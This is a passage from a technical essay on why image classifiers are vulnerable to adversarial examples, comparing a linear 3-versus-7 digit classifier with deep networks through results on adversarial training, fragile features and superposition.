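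The cosine between the weight vectors would be more informative than the transfer rate. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part and an independent chance error, and the errors have the same typical size. The cosine between two vectors is then roughly the square of the cosine between either one and the shared part. If the weight vectors of classifiers trained on two halves of the 3s and 7s had a cosine of 0.81, each would have a cosine of about 0.9 with the shared part. If they had a cosine of 0.5, about half of each vector's squared length would be chance error.

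Weights can also be stable without marking class information, like the noise-cancelling weights in Haufe and colleagues' simulations. So if different training sets produce similar weights, that is evidence that the weights aren't due to chance, but it doesn't show whether they cancel noise or use fragile evidence of the class.

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that chance could explain some of the weights in their classifier of 5s and 7s. In any finite training set, a useless pixel will usually have a slight correlation with the label by chance, typically about 0.009 with 12,396 images. But when they trained classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels and then added weaker ones, accuracy rose as robustness fell. At least some of the weakly correlated pixels therefore seem to help, either as evidence or by cancelling noise.

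### What should happen as the training set grows

The linear explanation predicts no change by itself, because it applies to any linear classifier, whatever its weights.

According to the boundary tilting explanation, the tilt that comes from fitting noise should fade, along with the adversarial examples that Tanay and Griffin call type 2. Their type 1 examples should remain, because they affect even the most accurate linear classifier.

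Fragile evidence should also remain, as the weak inputs do in Tsipras and colleagues' model. Noise-cancelling weights should settle at the values determined by the true pixel covariance rather than shrink towards zero.

More data might not make the pattern easier to recognise. If the total loss grows with the number of images while the strength of an L2 penalty stays fixed, the penalty loses influence as images are added. It would then do less to limit the large alternating weights that cancelling noise can require. Those weights could produce a stable speckle even as the random speckle from a small sample fades.

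## Does training for robustness produce recognisable weights?

A larger training set might leave the speckle in place, because speckled weights would still lower the ordinary training loss. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on attacked images. If speckled weights help an attacker most, it should remove the speckle and might leave weights that look like a 3 and a 7.

### The loss under attack

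The worst perturbation lowers every image's margin yz (its score, counted as positive when the classifier is right) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss under attack is therefore

log(1 + exp(−(yz − ε‖w‖₁)))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this form for their digit classifier. Galloway and colleagues point out an error in the printed formula, which penalises large weights on 3s but rewards them on 7s. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved that the same simplification works for any attack norm, with the dual norm replacing the L1 norm, and for any convex loss that never rises as the margin grows.

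The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the ordinary loss. Both push each weight towards zero, but weight decay does so with constant strength λ, while the strength under adversarial training is ε times the average probability, over the images, that the model gives to the wrong digit after the attack. At ε = 0.25, an image adds a push of 0.0017 if its margin after the attack is 5, 0.125 if it is on the boundary, and 0.248 if its margin is −5.

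The penalty can therefore fade once the model classifies attacked images correctly and confidently. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage over weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights even when the margins are already large. They successfully trained a deep network on all ten digits with ε = 0.25, but with an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer, the network misclassified more than 5% of its training images.

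Galloway and colleagues object that this is a single result, and that the original paper reports no weight decay experiment on the logistic regression itself. They also doubt that the penalty fades in practice. It fades only for images that the model still classifies correctly and confidently after the attack, and few 3s and 7s meet that condition at ε = 0.25. In their own runs, the penalty did not disappear.

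L2 weight decay can be described as scaling the loss, and adversarial training as shifting the data. Weight decay shrinks all the margins by the same factor, which gives correctly classified images more influence and so limits how far the boundary tilts. Adversarial training under an L2 limit subtracts ε from every image's distance to the boundary. If ε is large enough, the whole training set ends up on the wrong side of the boundary.

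For this reason Galloway and colleagues consider weight decay the sounder method, and they worry that a large ε could teach a model to prefer wrong answers. That seems unlikely if training minimises the loss above. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and when ε is very large the minimum is a weight of zero for every pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear regression. With digits, an attacker at ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey, which leaves nothing to learn, and Galloway and colleagues found that training failed at that value.

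### Which pixels keep their weight

The loss under attack also determines which pixels a classifier uses. Giving a pixel a small weight helps by an amount that depends on how much the pixel differs between the two classes, but it carries a penalty of ε per unit of weight. At the minimum, a pixel has nonzero weight only if its average brightness differs between the classes by at least 2ε, with each image counted in proportion to how badly the model does on it under attack. This is much the same test that defines a robustly useful pixel. Ordinary training has no such threshold, so it gives some weight to almost any pixel that differs between the classes.

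Tsipras and colleagues looked for this threshold in their linear classifiers of 5s and 7s. They used ε = 0.2 and a cruder rule, which counts all images equally. Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation with the label. The sum of absolute weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69, so the attacker's largest possible shift in the score fell from 8.2 to 2.7. The fall in the sum means little alone, because shrinking all the weights and the bias together changes no answers. Accuracy under attack is the better measure:

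| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Attacked, training images | Attacked, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.38% | 92.10% | 13.69% | 14.95% |
| Adversarial | 94.05% | 70.05% | 76.05% | 74.65% |

Some of these figures must be wrong. In the last row, the classifier does better on attacked test images than on clean ones, which is impossible on the same images because an attacker can always leave an image alone. 13.69 appears both as an accuracy and as a sum of weights, which may be a copying error. The six-point gap between training and test accuracy also looks large for such a simple model. The broad result, that accuracy under attack rose from about 14% to about 75%, is plausible. We can't tell from the table how much clean test accuracy fell, but accuracy on the training images suggests a drop of about four percentage points.

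When the same team used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, the classifier could be more robust than the adversarially trained one. This is odd, because adversarial training could have produced exactly the same weights. One possible explanation is that adversarial training minimises a loss, and a lower loss can come with a higher error rate. Training may also have stopped too early.

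Training may well be slow. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied logistic regression under per-pixel attacks, in cases where some linear classifier can get every training example right even after the attack. They proved that gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the direction with the largest margin under attack. But after t steps the remaining distance can be as large as about ln ln t / ln t.

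Their example has two inputs and two training points of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), with ε = 0.25. Ordinary training settles on weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Adversarial training tends towards (1, 0), because the attacker can reduce the second input of the first point to zero. After a million steps, the formula still puts the weights about 11 degrees from that direction. For any ε and any number of steps, they also constructed data on which the loss stays a fixed amount above its minimum. The 3s and 7s probably don't meet the separability condition at ε = 0.25, so these rates show that convergence can be slow but don't predict its speed on those digits.

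A threshold on each pixel's own evidence also affects noise cancelling. In the earlier two-pixel example, minimising the loss under attack keeps the noise-cancelling weights (1, −1) for any ε below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, it drops the second pixel and the weights become (1, 0), which show exactly where the signal is. These weights are readable, but the classifier loses most of its ability. Clean accuracy falls from 100% to 54%, and at ε = 0.6 accuracy under attack rises from zero to only 52%, hardly better than guessing.

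### Dots instead of strokes

Dropping the weak pixels should remove the noisy border from the picture of the signs, but what remains may not look like a digit. If two neighbouring pixels carry the same evidence, an L1 penalty is the same whether one has a weight of 1 or each has a weight of 0.5, so if one pixel is slightly better, it can end up with all the weight. An L2 penalty is lower when the weight is shared, because the squares add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Strokes are made of neighbouring pixels that carry much the same evidence, so per-pixel robustness would probably leave scattered dots where an L2 penalty leaves broad areas.

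Theory and data from linear regression support this. Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training with the lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. They varied the strength of each method on records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each, and found that training against an L∞ attack gave weights almost indistinguishable from the lasso's. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) treats linear adversarial training as an alternative to the lasso for this reason.

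Galloway and colleagues provide the evidence for 3s and 7s. All of these results are for their logistic regressions except the first, which is the original one:

| Training | Clean error | Error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7, no further training | 5.2% | 60% |
| The same start, then training with L2 decay | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 decay (λ = 3.25) | about 4% | 64% |
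| Random start, L1 decay (λ = 3.25) | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Almost all of the drop in error under attack, from 99% to 59%, comes from the starting weights. Training with L2 decay then recovers about a percentage point of clean accuracy and barely changes the error under attack. The researchers could clearly see a 3 and a 7 in these weights. But with 59% error under attack, the classifier does worse than a coin toss, so it is not robust at this ε.

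The models with lower error under attack have a different kind of weight vector. At the same clean error, L1 decay gives much lower error under attack than L2 decay, as expected when the attack's effect depends on the L1 norm of the weights. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, found the same principle in exact calculations for linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs. Penalising the norm dual to the attack during adversarial training could improve both accuracy and robustness compared with penalising other norms. The choice of norm mattered more as the perturbations grew, particularly when data were scarce.

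Adversarial training halves the error under attack compared with the recognisable weights, with about the same error on clean images. On the standard test set, that would be roughly 590 wrong answers under attack instead of 1,200, and about 80 on clean images in both cases. But Galloway and colleagues thought anyone could see from the trained model's weights that it was a poor fit. Most of the weights had shrunk towards zero and a few had become large. When the researchers adjusted an image step by step to raise such a model's score, the result didn't look like a natural digit, although the model classified it with high confidence. They reached the same solution from every starting point, including the average 3 minus the average 7, so training had removed the recognisable pattern in those initial weights.

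### The danger of a single test

They did not accept the 29% as proof of robustness either. With a very strong L1 penalty (λ = 32), they reduced the error under attack to 25%, but warned readers not to conclude much from it. An error rate at a single ε describes only one attack, and a researcher who tunes a model to lower that rate may be overfitting to the attack.

To show this, they changed only a few pixels, but by as much as they liked. They found the largest and smallest weights of the models tuned for per-pixel attacks and set the corresponding pixels to white. A few such pixels were enough to reduce accuracy to chance. The classifier with no defence coped well with this attack, but not with the sign pattern. The classifier with L2 decay, whose weights were recognisable, held up reasonably well against both, and its accuracy declined slowly as the attacks got stronger.

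Some made-up weights show why. Suppose the absolute weights add up to 10, so that the worst attack at ε = 0.25 shifts the score by 2.5. If 400 pixels share the total equally, each has a weight of 0.025, and turning 20 blank pixels white shifts the score by 0.5 at most. If only 25 pixels share it, each has a weight of 0.4, and turning 20 blank pixels of the same sign white shifts the score by 8. Concentrating the weight therefore makes the classifier much more vulnerable to an attacker who changes a few pixels completely, but no more vulnerable to one who changes every pixel slightly. A few dead pixels in a camera could do similar damage without an attacker.

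Whether L2 decay is better depends on which attacks one expects, and the few-pixel attack was designed with knowledge of the weights. Still, the sparse model did replace one weakness with another. Galloway and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over the whole range of perturbation sizes, for several norms.

### When the attacker's limit is distance

Theory predicts that training against an L2 attack produces weights that are easier to recognise. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two normally distributed classes with opposite averages, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ. Their learner estimates μ and Σ from the data and classifies with the weights Σ⁻¹μ, the inverse-covariance rule that cancels noise. The attacker moves each training example by an L2 distance of up to ε to make it as unlikely as possible under the learner's current estimate.

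They proved that the learner still finds the true averages. (The proof is for a slightly relaxed problem, which becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.) Only the covariance changes. Along a direction with true variance v, the learner ends up with the variance

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as ε rises. With no attack, 1/λ is zero and the formula gives back v. Otherwise every direction gets some extra variance, which matters little if v was large and a great deal if it was small. The learner behaves as if the low-variance directions were noisier than they are, much as ridge regression does.

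The earlier example with two directions shows the effect. The averages differ by 10 along a direction with variance 100, and by 0.1 along one with variance 0.01:

| 1/λ | Weight, high-variance direction | Weight, low-variance direction | Angle from the difference of averages | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 89° | 76% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 82° | 70% |
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 42° | 69% |
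| 10 | 0.084 | 0.0097 | 6° | 69% |

Ilyas and colleagues proved the formula only for attacks below some size, so the lower rows only illustrate a trend. Nearly all of the accuracy loss happens in the first step, while the weights are still 82 degrees from the difference of averages. The later steps make the picture recognisable with almost no further loss.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training reduces the largest possible angle between the weights and the difference of class averages, taken over all pairs of averages. Their formula also implies that robust training brings the ratio between any two variances closer to one, which can only reduce the angle or leave it unchanged. The weakness is in the attacker, which makes an example look unlike its own class. That isn't the same as making it look like the other class, and a logistic regression has no model of what its classes look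 like. Ilyas and colleagues suggest seeing robust training as a prior, a built-in preference for features that fit the attacker's measure of distance, which needn't improve classification.

Studies of regression reach a similar conclusion without that assumption. Ribeiro and colleagues found that training against an L2 attack gives nearly the same weights as ridge regression, except that it sets them all to zero once the attack is large enough. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed training on normally distributed inputs, with one new random example at each step. If training converges, the final weights are those of a ridge regression whose penalty is not set in advance but depends on the size of the weights relative to the model's typical error. Since a strong ridge penalty turns the weights towards the difference between the class averages,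 training against a sufficiently large L2 attack should do so too, much as the lowest setting of C did in Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines.

Robust weights should be recognisable when the attacker's limit is an L2 distance, but needn't be when the limit applies to each pixel, as it did in the original experiment. In the best evidence on 3s and 7s for the per-pixel attack, the classifier with recognisable weights fails twice as often as the one with unrecognisable weights, and both make two and a half times as many errors on unperturbed images as the original classifier.

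The L2 prediction still lacks a good test on these digits. Galloway and colleagues trained on perturbations that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign. After 10,000 steps, the perturbation had broad, smooth areas like those in the average digits, with sharp speckle on top, but they report that the weights were similar to those from sign-based training. These perturbations may have been close to the per-pixel kind, as in the researchers' attack with scaled-up and clipped weights. A cleaner experiment would train with perturbations at several fixed L2 norms and measure the deviation angle and both error rates.

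## Does the linear case explain deep networks?

Few people would now use logistic regression to recognise images, so the 3s and 7s matter mainly if deep networks fail for the same reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they do. Designers deliberately make networks behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. For example, the commonly used rectified linear unit (ReLU) adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a network is nearly linear around an image, its gradient there acts much like a weight vector, and a single step of the fast gradient sign method should fool it.

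In 2014, perturbations computed by treating a deep network as linear usually fooled it. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of altered digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 0.1, on pixel values rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the network's ten scores for a single digit as they varied ε. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This counted against an earlier guess that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered through image space.

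"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggests that a network learns roughly what a linear classifier would learn from the same images. The paper tests this by giving a softmax regression digits altered to fool a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. In the same comparison, a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. Some agreement is expected anyway, since an altered 4 passes for a 9 more easily than for a 0. The 84.6% also excludes digits that the softmax regression got right. When those are included, it gave the maxout network's wrong answer 54.6% of the time.

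Ilyas and colleagues object that some attacks succeed where the linear approximation fails, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Near-linearity explains why a single, easily computed step often fools a network, but a network can be easy to fool without being nearly linear.

### Fainter and finer perturbations

Tanay and Griffin thought the digit classifier was a poor guide to deep networks. The change that fooled GoogLeNet was about 36 times smaller per pixel than the one that fooled the logistic regression, and it consisted mostly of fine detail. Image size couldn't explain the difference, because enlarging the digits had not made the perturbations fainter. They found it hardly surprising that a visible pattern resembling a 3 minus a 7 could fool a simple model, and didn't think this explained why far better models fail on changes nobody can see.

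However, their comparison changes the images as well as the model. On the same digits, with the same single-step attack, the maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the images and the softmax regression 99.9%. Karpathy's weakly regularised linear classifier failed on photographs after almost invisible changes. Much of the difference in perturbation size may therefore come from photographs being harder to classify than digits. A single-step attack also understates how vulnerable a network is, so the comparison on digits doesn't show that depth helps.

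The fine texture is harder to dismiss. Tanay and Griffin produced it in a linear classifier by letting it overfit, and they proposed that overfitting also causes a curved version of boundary tilting in deep networks. They admitted that nobody knew how to regularise a deep network well enough to prevent this. They thought it possible that no regularisation would work, because networks often have more adjustable numbers than training images.

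If the perturbations come from overfitting, they consist of chance patterns in the training images, and nobody should be able to learn anything about new images from them.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from perturbations alone. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and chose a wrong label for every training image. They then altered each image in 100 small steps until the network gave it the chosen label, keeping the L2 norm of the change within 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers would change each one by about two levels out of 255. An altered picture of a bird, now labelled "cat", still looked like a bird, so the new training set seemed entirely mislabelled to a person.

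The researchers trained a fresh network on these images and labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. They did this with two kinds of wrong label. In one version they drew each label at random. In the other they used a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all birds became "cats" and all deer became "dogs". They repeated both versions on photographs of nine groups of animals from ImageNet, with a larger limit of 3:

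| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine animal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than those for the animal groups, which are uneven because 118 of their 203 original categories are dogs.

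The fixed labels are a harder test because a network could fit these training images by learning, for example, to label birds as cats, and it would then get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The new network learned some of this, and gave the shifted label to 16.2% of the test images. But it gave the correct label to 43.7%, so it relied more on the faint perturbations than on the visible animals.

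The result changed when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network. Perturbations within the same small limit rarely change that network's answer, so they should contain little that another network could use. A network trained on them with fixed labels scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

Overfitting alone can't explain these results. As Engstrom and colleagues argued, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify unaltered images.

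The perturbations were not necessarily direct evidence of the class, though. For example, the two-pixel classifier with weights (1, −1) subtracts shared noise. Suppose someone perturbs every image just enough to reverse the sign of x₁ − x₂, and swaps the labels. The difference still matches the new labels perfectly, so a new classifier would learn the same weights and classify every unaltered image correctly. Yet half of each perturbation falls on a pixel that is unrelated to the class. The experiment can therefore rule out useless tilt as the whole explanation, but it can't distinguish fragile evidence from noise cancelling.

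Another possibility, raised by Eric Wallace in a published comment, is that the new network was in effect copying the old one. Such copying works for a logistic regression, whose weights can be recovered from its answers on about as many points as it has inputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that deep networks are too flexible for the same reasoning to apply, and that their experiments also worked when the two networks had different architectures.

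The same experiment would be hard to interpret on the 3s and 7s, because a linear classifier's worst perturbation is the same for every 3. A new classifier could separate the altered images by detecting the perturbation's speckle in the blank border, without learning anything about digits.

### Removing the fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to make a training set without fragile features. They used the outputs of the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network, which are the features the network adds up to choose a class. For each training image, they picked another image at random and altered it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same outputs in that layer, then gave it the first image's label. Anything left of the randomly chosen image was unrelated to this label, so only the adversarially trained network's features should have been useful for predicting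 it.

Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L2 attack, 0.25 | Accuracy under L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
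| Ordinary training, images with a robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images with an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The first and third rows use the same kind of network and training, so the training images account for the difference. Architecture and training method alone therefore don't explain a network's vulnerability. But making the robust images required an already robust network, and much of that network's robustness didn't carry over to the one trained on them. Part of the loss came from testing on a different kind of image from those used in training, since accuracy under the weaker attack was 62.5% on new test images made by the same procedure as the training images.

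### Robust features that leak into the labels

Perturbations can also contain traces of robust features. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Giving every image a random label removes the feature's correlation with the label. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label in every image, which creates a slight correlation that a network could learn. This can't happen if every cat is labelled a dog and every dog a cat, because the feature still strongly indicates the original class after the attack.

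Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten features from a linear classifier trained to be robust. Goh trained a new linear classifier on the altered images, using only those features. When the training labels were random, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Goh attributed at least 23.5 of the original experiment's 88 points of accuracy to leakage, and called this a weak lower bound because nonlinear robust features might leak more.

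The 88 appears to be a mistake, since it matches the result for the animal photographs and the CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%. The robust features added 13.5 points to the 10% expected from guessing. Either way, leakage explains a noticeable part of the result with random labels. With fixed labels, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing and shows no sign of leakage. Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

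### Perturbations that teach nothing

An attacker can also fool a network without using features that help on other images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained one target network and ten others on CIFAR-10. Each step of the attack pushed the target network towards a wrong label while pushing the other ten towards the right one. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network, and repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels:

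| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, per-pixel limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, per-pixel limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, L2 limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's images scored below 10% on the correct labels because they had learned the shifted ones, which they gave to between 71% and 76% of ordinary test images. Even with the standard per-pixel attack, they gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%), the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found. How much a network learns from perturbations therefore depends on the attack. Nakkiran's L2 limit was 2.5, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used.

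Nakkiran also built a case in which overfitting is the only plausible cause of the vulnerability. Every image was all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A linear classifier can tell the two classes apart even if every pixel changes by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through them, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image.

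This resembles Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier that fitted images of pure noise. The deep network was more flexible, but it also became fragile almost everywhere.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results, but replied that removing a network's faults would still leave the adversarial examples that come from useful features. They also thought that Nakkiran's experiment strengthened the link between learning and transfer. In their own experiments, the architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also the ones most often fooled by them. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this pattern, because other networks neither learned from them nor were fooled by them.

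Boundary tilting by overfitting therefore describes some adversarial examples of deep networks, but not all of those that standard attacks find. Nobody has reliably estimated what proportion it describes. Crawford and colleagues found that many small perturbations affected only one network, which suggests that examples caused by overfitting are common when the attacker can make only small changes.

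### Fragile parts of recognisable objects

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested whether fragile features are linked to recognisable parts of an object, such as a dog's nose. They trained networks on the mislabelled kind of image, so that the networks would learn only fragile features, then tested these networks on images containing only the features of a robust network. The networks did better than guessing, which they could not have done if the two kinds of feature were unrelated.

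With random labels, the networks classified between 21% and 23% of such images from CIFAR-10 correctly. With fixed labels, which guard against leakage, accuracy was between 11% and 14%, only slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing. The advantage was clearer on photographs of nine kinds of animal, where accuracy with fixed labels was between 22% and 24%, compared with the researchers' figure of 11% for chance.

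The evidence supports the modest claim that some fragile features occur together with the robust ones. A perturbation might change fine details of fur, noses and whiskers all over a photograph and look like static, even though each detail belongs to a dog.

Springer and colleagues also found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong class transferred to other networks far better when made on a slightly robust network. They took this as a sign that networks share their robust features more than their fragile ones.

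### Superposition

None of these experiments shows what happens inside a network. One proposal is that the weakness comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up some of the others. This interference usually does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active in any one image. The network can also remove weak interference by subtracting a small amount from each reading.

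A network can suppress interference between overlapping features by subtracting a constant from each feature's reading, but an attacker can get around this. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and the network subtracts 0.3 from its reading before applying a ReLU. An ordinary image that fully activates two of the others produces interference of 0.2, so the ReLU outputs zero. An attacker who instead activates all 50 by 0.1 produces interference of 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0.2 and the network responds as if the feature were present. Many small changes add up to a large one, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, with overlaps between features in place of the weights on pixels.

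Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think that perturbations look like noise because the attack activates many features that have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target. They also think that networks learn from mislabelled images because the perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images.

One test of the idea used a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more of them per dimension. The test covered 30 such networks with different amounts of superposition, ranging from networks whose features were always active to networks whose features were each active a tenth of the time. The networks had no classes, so the attacks were designed to worsen the reconstruction, using an L2 change 10%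 the size of the average input.

Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Making features rarer increased superposition but also changed the data, so the rise in vulnerability may not be due to superposition alone. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and here the ordinary and adversarially trained networks saw data with equally rare features. In one pair of networks, the ordinary network's features interfered about twice as much on average as the robust network's.

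### What happens in larger networks

Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition there indirectly. They applied sparse autoencoders to several copies of ResNet18, an image network, which other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few directions. The more robust the copy of ResNet18, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations with a given number of directions. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, and couldn't think of another explanation.

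At the last layer, ordinary images activated an average of 126 directions, while images altered by a many-step attack activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. A single-step attack raised the average only to 128.

The evidence from ResNet18 is weaker than that from the small networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that other, untested differences between the networks might affect how well an autoencoder works. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead estimates the number of stored features from how evenly an autoencoder's activity is spread. By this measure, adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. It can add features when a network has spare capacity, but it removes them when the task is hard for the network.

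In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which they could calculate both the correct answer and the best attack. Each input contains several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Researchers can recalculate the totals after an attack to check whether the correct class has changed.

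If a is the right class and b the wrong one, the best L2 attack is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where E contains the weights leading into the narrow layer, and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the attacks that a standard search found had a cosine of 0.97 with this prediction. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the cosine was 0.92. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the researchers failed to produce a single adversarial example in 1,000 attempts.

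The main version of this network has no ReLUs, so its two layers multiply out to a single linear classifier, and the formula gives its weight vector for telling class b from class a. The correct weights would be zero for every other class. But the directions for seven classes can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the network has to give weight to the inputs for unrelated classes, and an attacker can change those inputs without changing the true answer. The linear classifier therefore has the wrong weights for a new reason, unrelated to overfitting, fragile evidence or noise.

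The experiment also gives a reason attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different starting points arranged the classes differently when the inputs were independent, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final scores. An attack that made one of them classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects well when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had 10, one for each class (0.16).

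But Shi and colleagues observe that the networks remained easy to fool at every width. Interference in the final layer influences which perturbation an attack finds, but reducing it did not make the networks robust. Features might still interfere in earlier layers, where the researchers had no list of features to check.

### Superposition is not necessary

The digit classifier shows that adversarial examples can exist without superposition, which suggests a limit to this explanation. The classifier is a logistic regression on pixels and has no hidden layer in which to store features, yet a small perturbation flips nearly all its answers.

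Superposition, as Stevinson and colleagues define it, requires that the stored features can be approximately recovered. The digit classifier doesn't meet this definition, because it reduces 784 pixels to a single score, and nobody could recover the pixel values from that one number. One could still defend the superposition explanation by arguing, as Tanay and Griffin believed, that the digit classifier's adversarial examples are of a different kind from those of deep networks. Superposition might then still be necessary for the kind found in deep networks.

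The researchers who favour superposition as an explanation mostly make limited claims for it. Gorton and Lewis argue that it is at least part of the cause of adversarial examples, and seriously consider that it may be the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues state that it is sufficient but not necessary, and expect it to matter most in networks with little spare capacity. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

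### Where the comparison fails

Many small changes add up across hidden features just as they do across pixels, so this part of the linear account holds for deep networks. The account's claim about fragile evidence also holds for deep networks, where the mislabelled images support it better than any experiment has in the digit classifier.

A single unreadable perturbation of a deep network reveals much less about the whole model than the pattern for 3s and 7s reveals about the logistic regression. For the logistic regression, the worst per-pixel perturbation gives the sign of every weight, and it is the same for every 3. For a network, it depends on the slopes around one image, which may be different around the next. Nakkiran's experiment also shows that one network can have both perturbations that contain useful features and perturbations that do not.

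Deep networks can also become more resistant to adversarial perturbations than linear classifiers. A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can't stay constant around each training image and still differ between the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a hidden layer and enough units can represent such a function, although training may not find it. Adversarial training reduced their maxout network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to 0.78%. Those altered digits came from a single-step attack, but Tsipras and colleagues' network later withstood a stronger attack on most digits. After the same kind of adversarial training, Galloway and colleagues' logistic regression still misclassified altered digits more often than the maxout network did, and it lost accuracy on ordinary digits.

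Adversarial training also changed the weights differently. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the maxout network's weights became more localised and easier to interpret, while Galloway and colleagues found that the average digits disappeared from the logistic regression's weights.

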